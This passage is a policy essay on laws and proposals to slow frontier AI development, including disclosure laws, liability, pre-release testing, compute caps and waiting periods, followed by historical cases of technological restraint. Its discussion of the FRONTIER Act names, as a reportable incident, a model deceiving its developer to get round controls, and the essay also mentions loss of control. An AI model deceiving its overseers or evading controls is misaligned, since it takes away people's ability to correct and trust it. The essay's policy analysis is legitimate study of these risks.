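| Testing with a power to block | A model crosses a size threshold | A regulator, often with outside auditors | No release, and fines | Using the model only inside the company |
| Funding conditions | Someone applies for public money | The funding agency | Loss of the money | Private money |
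| Compute cap | A developer's spending crosses a threshold | A regulator | Fines and court orders | Counting research as something else |
| Waiting period | A developer finishes a new model | A regulator | Fines and court orders | Doing the research with exempt models |

### Laws already on the books

The American laws passed so far mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe and gives the European Commission stronger powers.

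| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, rules for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | In force since January 2026 | Duties start in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Size of training run | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
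| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict or recall it in the EU |

Here, 10²⁶ operations means a hundred trillion trillion single arithmetic steps. In 2026 EU legislators postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products to August 2028, but did not change the dates for frontier models. Developers whose models were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

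SB 53 imposes modest duties, but it lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. OpenAI's pledge to pause at a "critical" level of danger may therefore have some legal force. But a $1 million fine is tiny compared with the almost $3 billion that a six-week delay could cost a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The EU's fine of 3% of annual revenue is closer to that amount, at about $2 billion for Anthropic based on its third-quarter revenue. But EU law has limited reach, because a company that keeps its newest model inside an American laboratory has not put it on the European market.

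### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes a company that rushes expect to pay for more of the damage it causes, but only if victims can win in court. Under ordinary American negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. That is difficult when most of the evidence is in the developer's records and nobody has settled what reasonable care means for an AI agent.

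The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position might then have to prove only what the agents did to it, not that OpenAI had been careless.

Even strict liability works poorly against a company that can't pay. In the earlier example, an early release earned $3 billion but added a one-percentage-point chance of $500 billion in damage. A company that could pay for all of that damage expects to lose $5 billion, so it waits. A start-up worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $0.1 billion and it goes ahead. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but only up to the amount insurers can cover.

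Some people would rely mainly on the courts. In *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, Ball (2025) drafted a statute that combined disclosure with common-law liability and a three-year national "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules. Relying on courts has the advantage that they judge harm that has already happened, so officials don't have to predict it. But the law then acts only after the harm, which is little use against an irreversible disaster.

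Amodei wants AI companies to face both legislation and liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses a passage in which he writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. If it did, a developer would have no financial reason to do more than the legal minimum.

### Testing models and blocking them

If a government can block the release of models that fail safety tests, developers have a strong reason to make their models pass, because they earn nothing from a model they can't release. This power works even against a company with no money to pay damages. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave the example of aviation regulators, who can ground unsafe aircraft. He wanted similar tests of AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated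 research that could make the other three worse.

The idea predates his essay. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that in 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing at the Department of Energy for any developer above a compute threshold. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws.

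*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later, more detailed bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
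| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Every advanced model needs approval | Models must meet government standards, and the government can block them |
| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | The regulator can set them |

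The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act would let developers release a model unless the government intervened. A slow or understaffed agency would delay safe models under the MONITOR Act and let dangerous ones through under the FRONTIER Act.

What triggers a bill's powers matters as much as the powers themselves. A summary of the July version of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four require no harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, so officials could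 learn of a near miss in time to act on it.

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, set a much higher threshold for blocking a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. These thresholds protect developers from having a model blocked over something trivial. But someone would have to show in advance that a new model could do that much harm, and the July break-in did far less.

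Developers can avoid a pre-release test by using a model only inside the company, so the SAFE AI Act also requires tests before internal use.

That bill also comes closest to regulating speed. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The sponsors' outline also includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

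The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the software tasks that Anthropic's best model can complete kept growing as fast as it did from 2024 to 2026, it would increase about fiftyfold in those 18 months.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei set out what he thinks a federal law should contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the proposals:

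1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model. The government can block releases, and also training and internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
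4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For example, a company must wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle goes well beyond Amodei's June essay, which discussed blocking deployment. A government that can stop a training run can slow frontier AI development directly. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

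The fifth principle is the most ambitious and the least developed. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and warns that hurried policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. A legislator could turn the first four principles into a bill fairly easily, but for the fifth she would have to choose what to measure and what limit to set.

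### Why funding conditions have little effect on AI companies

Governments have often influenced science by deciding what to pay for, as the United States did when it paused funding for some risky virus experiments. A funding agency can require safety reviews, delay publication or refuse a project without a new criminal law. This works on university researchers because they need grants.

A frontier company doesn't need government research grants. The National Science Foundation, which supports most fields of American science, has a budget of about $9 billion a year, while Anthropic spent $5 billion in three months on compute rented at short notice. Governments have somewhat more influence as customers, and could buy AI only from developers that accept outside evaluators. But a company that earns most of its revenue from private customers can turn down a government contract, as Anthropic did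 when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

### California's proposal to cap research compute

On 7 December California legislators introduced bills that directly address the pace of research. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that they said the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The main bill on this subject is Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It relies mainly on a compute cap and a waiting period, so in practice it would slow research more than halt it.

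*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains how the bill would limit frontier research. From 1 April 2027, a "very large frontier developer" could use only a set percentage of its compute for this research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The rule would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research over the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill does not yet specify the percentage.

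A cap on the share of compute a company may use for research has an advantage over most limits, because the company can sell the compute it can't use for research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a developer that puts 64% of its compute into making its models more capable and 19% into serving customers. Under a cap of about 20%, the share serving customers would rise to 51%. For a company as short of compute as Anthropic, the extra sales would offset part of the cost of the delay. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would postpone an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by a year.

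Because the cap limits research to a share of a company's total compute, it allows more research compute as the company grows. Lowering that share from 64% to 15% cuts research compute to less than a quarter. A company that doubled its total compute every year would be back at the original amount after about two years, unless the regulator lowered the cap.

Lifland and two colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which supports SB 27 and has advised one of its co-sponsors, so their criticisms deserve particular attention. They point out that each developer could choose how to measure its own compute, and would pick the method that made its research look smallest. Independent checks would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, a company that obeyed would have to trust that its rivals were obeying too.

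Penalties could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation on each day. The percentage is also blank. At $1 million a day, ignoring the rule for six weeks would cost a company $42 million. At 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue a day, it would cost about $2.9 billion, roughly what the company might gain by saving that much time.

### What a waiting period would gain

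SB 27's second mechanism is a waiting period, whose length is undecided, that would start when a developer last changed a new model's weights. During this period, the developer could test the model, continue training it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a federal version and already has Anthropic wait 14 days.

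A simple model shows how much time this could save. Suppose that building a successor takes 120 days of work with the old model, and that the new model doubles the speed. If the company has to wait w days, it gets through w days of the work in that time. The remaining 120 − w days of work then take half as long, so the total is

T = w + (120 − w)/2

| Wait | Time to build the successor | Delay |
|---|---|---|
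| None | 60 days | None |
| 14 days | 67 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 45 days |

Each day of waiting delays the successor by only half a day, because the researchers keep working with the old model. The delay is longer when the new model speeds up research more. If it made research ten times as fast, the successor would take 12 days with no wait and 66 days with a 60-day wait. The rule would reduce the speedup from tenfold to less than twofold. Amodei is referring to this effect when he compares the wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

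The model leaves out several things that would change the result:

- Training runs and the construction of data centres take time that faster research can't remove. If they set the pace, a waiting period may cost the company almost nothing.
- A company could release a series of small improvements, none of them different enough to count as a new model.
- Delays add up over several generations of models.
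- The time is worth much less if the company doesn't use it to test the model and fix what it finds.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a more detailed forecasting model, in which AI improves over many steps. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The exact figures depend on uncertain assumptions about automated research, but the objection holds even if they are somewhat off, because Amodei has argued for gaining a year or two and his proposed wait would gain about four months.

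An exemption in SB 27 could shrink even this effect. The waiting period covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a developer could do its research with a smaller one. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained model below that threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that researchers would otherwise have to use. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

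The strictest of these proposals, a bill from Senator Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban avoids arguments about how many days to wait, but officials would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone finished building it.

### What the government did in 2026 without a new law

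While Congress debated, the Trump administration took two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market and delayed a third, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, all within about two months.

The Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Nolan reported that the company suspended both models entirely for several weeks. It probably had little choice, since it couldn't easily establish every user's nationality. Export control law suits emergencies because the department can act without the public notice and comment that most federal rules need, courts have limited power to review its decisions, and a deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

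OpenAI received a request, not an order. It began GPT-5.6 with a limited preview for trusted partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes OpenAI's announcement and argues that this made government approval of frontier models a formal practice. It doubts that OpenAI's consent was truly voluntary, because it is certain the company had noticed what happened to Anthropic.

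These episodes show that government can act fast enough to regulate AI, but they also justify the critics' complaint about how it acted. Nolan described the restrictions as having "few rules or transparency". Companies could not look up what a model had to do to pass, and the public could not check whether officials were treating Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, like any other company.

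The orders also delayed customers more than research, because staff with permission to use the models could still use them to develop the next ones. Export controls could slow frontier development more if they kept a laboratory's foreign researchers from using its best model, though that would be an arbitrary way to choose who stops working.

The administration has since applied more pressure through its Super Intelligence Force, which gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported. They note that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. That would give companies published standards and a procedure, which they lacked in the summer.

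### Could developers move out of reach?

A developer might respond to a strict law by leaving, but whether it escapes the law depends on what the law regulates. A rule about sales still applies to a company that moves, as long as it keeps selling to customers in the place it left. In 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A rule about research is easier to escape, because a company could run its experiments elsewhere and sell only the results.

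Moving frontier research to escape a law is expensive, because the research needs enormous data centres that take years to build, and companies have already committed to paying for capacity in particular places. A federal law would be harder to escape than a Californian one. Congress can also bind the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, as it has done with sanctions on Cuba.

Outsourcing may be a greater danger to SB 27 than relocation. A start-up too small for the bill to cover could use a large developer's newest model for AI research on the day of its release, while the developer had to wait. Lifland and colleagues worry that the large developer would end up with the results. Legislators could close part of this gap by applying the cap to research that a company pays for or later acquires.

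The federal government could also override state laws. A bipartisan draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would block state rules on AI model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposals. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

### Can regulators keep up?

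Most of these laws apply only to developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations. The number is easy to check and exempts small developers, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not how dangerous the model is. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. AI's growing role in research has probably shortened that time.

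Legislators can keep the definition from becoming outdated as quickly by letting a regulator update it. The European Commission can change its threshold and also designate a powerful model that falls below it. A spending threshold like SB 27's becomes outdated more slowly, because the leading companies will keep spending heavily even if each model becomes cheaper. These remedies give officials more discretion, so the officials' expertise matters more.

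Governments' lack of expertise is the harder problem. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until they are no longer easy to manage. Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, for pay no agency can match. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have given a new office only 180 days to write three sets of rules.

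Licensed private auditors can fill some of the gap, but they may come to depend on the companies they audit. That version of the bill would have required Congress's watchdog to report every year on whether the auditors remained independent. The industry has its own objections. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the bill's predecessor.

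Aviation regulation is a model for AI law, but it also shows the risk of letting companies help certify their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would reduce this risk if the government could recruit and keep them.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

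When Amodei proposed in June that government should have the power to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Laws can partly answer this objection by exempting smaller developers. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and SB 27 would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research.

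Among the companies the rules cover, a percentage cap on research compute would favour the largest. If every company may use 15% of its compute for research, one with ten times as many chips as its rival can still do ten times as much research. A cap on the absolute amount would narrow that gap, but it would also remove the leader's reward for having invested more, so the leader would fight it harder. A waiting period is better for challengers, because they can learn from a new model, and even rent it, before its developer may use it for research.

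Licensing carries a different risk, since officials who grant permission can use that power to favour particular companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, that draft would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Having a single decision-maker gives companies one clear procedure to follow, but it also means that a president who prefers one developer to another has only one official to pressure. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal therefore matter more under a licensing law than under a disclosure law.

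## What earlier restraints on research and industry show

A law to slow AI would achieve little if no society could hold back a profitable technology for long. Altman seemed to believe that none could in 2015, when he told Musk it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Strictly stated, the claim is that people will build anything possible and profitable. One clear exception would refute it, but a legislator also needs to know how common the exceptions are and what made them possible.

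### Surveys of technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, has listed about 160 cases in which people may have delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples with very different causes. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This suggests that even an imaginary ban can deter investors, though nobody chose to hold back the technology in that case. Maas says that many of the cases need much more analysis, so his total should not be read as a count of proven successes.

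The research group AI Impacts studied fewer cases in more depth. According to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, it chose cases where somebody had a strong incentive to go ahead with a technology but held back over ethical concerns or harm that would fall mainly on others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three such cases in the group's series of case studies, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), and estimated what people gave up.

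| | What held it back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Scientists' disapproval and campaigns against experiments | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Increasingly strict safety rules | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, or more |
| Human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Ethics boards | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives, or more |

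Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet, at a cost of perhaps $1–10 billion a year. Before 2006, scientists had such a strong taboo against the idea that they published only one or two papers a year on it. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Governments are unwilling to try geoengineering without outdoor experiments first, and opponents stopped both experiments that researchers attempted between 2010 and 2023. This restraint has since weakened, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor tests.

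The estimate for nuclear power depends heavily on which fuel it would replace. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Heninger supposed that nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of this, and that under different regulations their electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour. This would save 0.2 × 4 billion × $20, or $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths. If the plants replaced natural gas instead, AI Impacts estimates that they would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths.

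In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. Heninger estimated that such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. He took an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months and attributed two months' worth, $0.8–1.8 trillion, to the delay. The same method attributes about 100,000 American deaths to the delay, but comparing death rates before and after vaccination gives only 20,000. The ethics boards that review medical research had little reason to hurry. AI Impacts notes that people blame a board for approving a study that goes wrong but rarely praise it for one that succeeds.

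These totals exaggerate the temptation any one decision-maker resisted. A large country that paid for geoengineering would gain perhaps $10 billion a year, a hundredth or less of the worldwide benefit. Pfizer or Moderna might have earned a few billion dollars more from an earlier vaccine, while most of the benefit would have gone to the public. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of the project, Rick Korzekwa calls this gap the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies can charge their customers directly, so they keep more of the value they create.

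### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to building a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan American had just taken options on six. In private, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, Kennedy said, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle." In public, he admitted that competition "from across the Atlantic" had spurred the decision.

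The US government knew the supersonic transport was a doubtful project. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, reports that the Stanford Research Institute had found "no economic justification" for it. President Kennedy named three possible reasons to stop: technical failure, poor economics, and unacceptable noise from the sonic boom, the shock wave that a supersonic aircraft trails along the ground beneath it. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. Afterwards, about a quarter of the residents polled did not think they could learn to live with them. Boeing's design then grew to more than twice the planned weight, which made the boom worse. Two government reviews in 1969 were unfavourable, but President Nixon kept them confidential and continued the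 programme, saying he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport.

The opposition began with a few people working in their spare time. William Shurcliff, a physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and posted newsletters to some 4,000 members with an addressing machine he had built in his attic. Later a broader coalition recruited 15 prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left. Because the government was paying for the aircraft, Congress could stop it by cutting off the money, without having to pass a ban.

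In March 1971 the House refused the project further funds by 215 to 204, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46. The House reversed its decision by six votes in May, but the Senate struck out the money again, by 58 to 37 according to the roll-call database Voteview, and the project ended. Historians disagree about what decided the outcome. *The Great Boomdoggle* mostly credits public fear of the boom, whereas Primack and von Hippel think Congress finally acted because it had better uses for the money.

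Nixon (1971), in *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, called the March vote a "severe blow" to American leadership in aerospace. According to HistoryLink, 7,500 workers were laid off, but the foreign programmes gained very little. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, but only Air France and British Airways bought it, taking seven each. It burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a Boeing 747, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. The United States could also restrict its rivals' aircraft, and in 1973 the FAA closed a large market to Concorde by banning civil supersonic flight over American land.

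That ban has lasted more than 50 years, but it may soon end. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) describes a plan to replace it with a limit on the boom's strength at ground level. The limit would be about an eighteenth of what Boeing's design would have produced while cruising. When President Trump ordered the change in 2025, the chairman of the House aviation subcommittee revived the argument from rivalry, saying the change would keep the country competitive against "our foreign adversaries", as AIN (2025) reported.

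### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the types of experiment that worried them most.

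The letter had no legal force, and anyone who ignored it might have been first to an important discovery, but as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew each other and depended on the same funders and journals. The moratorium was also short. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions matched to the risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the early fears came to look exaggerated.

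By then the research had commercial value, and Genentech, a company founded in 1976, was racing university teams to produce human insulin in bacteria. The NIH rules were strictest for teams that used natural human genes, and in 1978 a Harvard group took its experiment to a secure British laboratory because it had no suitable one at home. Genentech won the race with a gene built from chemicals, which the rules did not cover. The rules affected how scientists did the work and who finished first, but they did not prevent a new industry from growing.

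### The pause on gain-of-function research

The kind of gain-of-function research that worries people makes a virus more dangerous or contagious to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said this would help health authorities recognise threatening strains, while critics said a leak could start a pandemic. Flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause that lasted a year.

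In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and sent the riskiest proposals to a review panel. The panel soon approved new work by both groups that had altered bird flu.

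The pause applied only to federally funded research. Privately funded laboratories could continue, as could foreign laboratories that did not rely on American grants. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. He also ended funding for such work in China and other "countries of concern", and asked for a plan to deal with research that has no federal funding. The first pause had lasted three years before case-by-case permission replaced it, and the second came under a president of the other party.

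### Export controls on encryption

For decades American law classed strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, because the government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites these rules as a precedent for restricting research, since they held back private development and use of cryptography until 1996. But they worked best while few people outside government wanted strong encryption. Once shops and banks moved online, almost every business had a reason to want it.

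In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. Meanwhile, American companies could generally offer foreign customers only weakened products. In 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries by 1999, so the export rules were also sending customers to foreign competitors.

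The government moved most commercial encryption off the weapons list in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000. The controls had delayed good security for ordinary users without preserving the government's advantage. Some of the harm persisted until at least 2015, when researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weakened encryption, which attackers could exploit.

### What the cases have in common with AI

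| | Reward for going ahead | Who could do it | How visible the work was | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Prestige, jobs and uncertain sales | One American company and two foreign programmes | Impossible to hide | Yes, for over 50 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific credit, then a large industry | A small number of laboratories | Visible to colleagues and funders | About seven months, then safety rules |
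| Gain-of-function research | Scientific credit and possible health benefits | A few dozen specialised laboratories | Visible to funders | Three years, then reviews and a second pause |
| Encryption | Secure commerce for the whole internet | Any good programmer | Almost invisible once online | No |
| Frontier AI | Possibly the largest of any technology | A few American and Chinese companies | Data centres are visible, but not what runs in them | Barely tried |

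Restraint lasted longest where few organisations could do the work and outsiders could see it, and failed where anyone could copy a file. But four cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, because encryption and the airliner, for example, differ in every column.

Few organisations are large enough to train a frontier model or build an airliner, and both take enormous amounts of equipment. A finished model, like encryption software, is easy to copy, especially if its developer releases the weights. Governments therefore have a better chance of restraining AI before a model exists than afterwards. Even then, inspectors need access to the computers. Korzekwa points out that anyone can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, while a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine.

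### Cases chosen because restraint succeeded

Both surveys looked for cases of restraint, so they can't show how common it is. Nobody knows how many tempting technologies people have had good reason to hold back. If there were 320 and people succeeded with 160, restraint works half the time, but if there were 16,000, the same 160 successes mean it works 1% of the time. Maas replies that there is also a bias in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't. Later observers may assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He is probably right that some successes are overlooked, but the total number of technologies is still unknown.

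The airliner, Asilomar and gain-of-function cases are famous partly because somebody held back, so they are better evidence of how restraint can work than of how often it does. The encryption case doesn't have this selection problem, because restraint failed there. Nuclear power largely avoids it too, because countries with access to much the same technology made different choices, which physics and profit can't fully explain. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany closed its last plants in 2023.

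Even rare cases of restraint disprove the strict belief that researchers never hold back from work they could gain from. He Jiankui's prison sentence for creating gene-edited babies shows that norms against a technology can fail, but the worldwide moratorium of 1974 on some recombinant DNA experiments held, although biologists could have gained by breaking it.

### Technologies that might have failed anyway

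The objection that people gave up nothing of value applies most strongly to the airliner. Concorde's poor sales suggest that Congress avoided a loss. NASA and American manufacturers looked at the idea again in the 1990s. According to Air & Space's *Why We Don't Have an SST*, Boeing concluded that a supersonic airliner would have to match the best ordinary aircraft for noise and economy, which was impossible, and NASA ended its programme in 1998. The case is therefore weak evidence that a country will give up a profitable technology, but it is better evidence about political will, because Congress refused the money even though Boeing, its workers and two powerful senators all wanted it.

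American nuclear power is a partial example of restraint slowing a technology. Cheap natural gas would have hurt the industry under any rules, but restraint contributed to its high costs. Reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s, and Heninger attributes much of the increase to stricter and constantly changing rules. Companies that built fewer plants also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so restricting a technology's use can slow its development. The effect may be weaker for AI, because a company can keep improving a model by using it internally.

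This objection clearly doesn't apply to recombinant DNA or encryption, since both became the basis of large industries. Scientists held back on recombinant DNA research for a few months, and the government failed to restrain anyone working on encryption. Gain-of-function research had little commercial value, so its restriction shows only that governments can restrain scientists who want credit and grants.

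### Rewards much smaller than AI's

None of these technologies promised anything like what investors expect from AI. Anthropic's spending commitments alone are nearly a thousand times what the government spent on the supersonic airliner, not adjusted for inflation. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that hardly any technologies have had the potential to raise output tenfold, so there is little history of regulating them. The closest parallel it finds is the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but its technology still spread.

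England was trying to keep its machines from foreigners while using them as fast as it could. Its failure, like the encryption case, is therefore a warning about export controls and weaker evidence on whether a country can slow its own industry. The paper is also mainly about whether regulation could hold back AI's economic effects for several decades, and it accepts that regulation may delay them. So the objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against the two- or three-month waits that Amodei proposes.

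A large reward can also undo restraint that has lasted for decades. Nuclear power is reviving in the United States, and AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, which opposes the revival, attributes it almost entirely to AI companies' demand for electricity. Restraint that depends on a technology being unprofitable may end when someone finds a profitable use for it.

Maas lists three features that helped past efforts at restraint and that were weak or absent in AI in 2022: a long, uncertain development path with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. AI still lacks the first two, because developers can sell each new model and several companies are competing. The third has changed, as most Americans now think AI is developing too fast.

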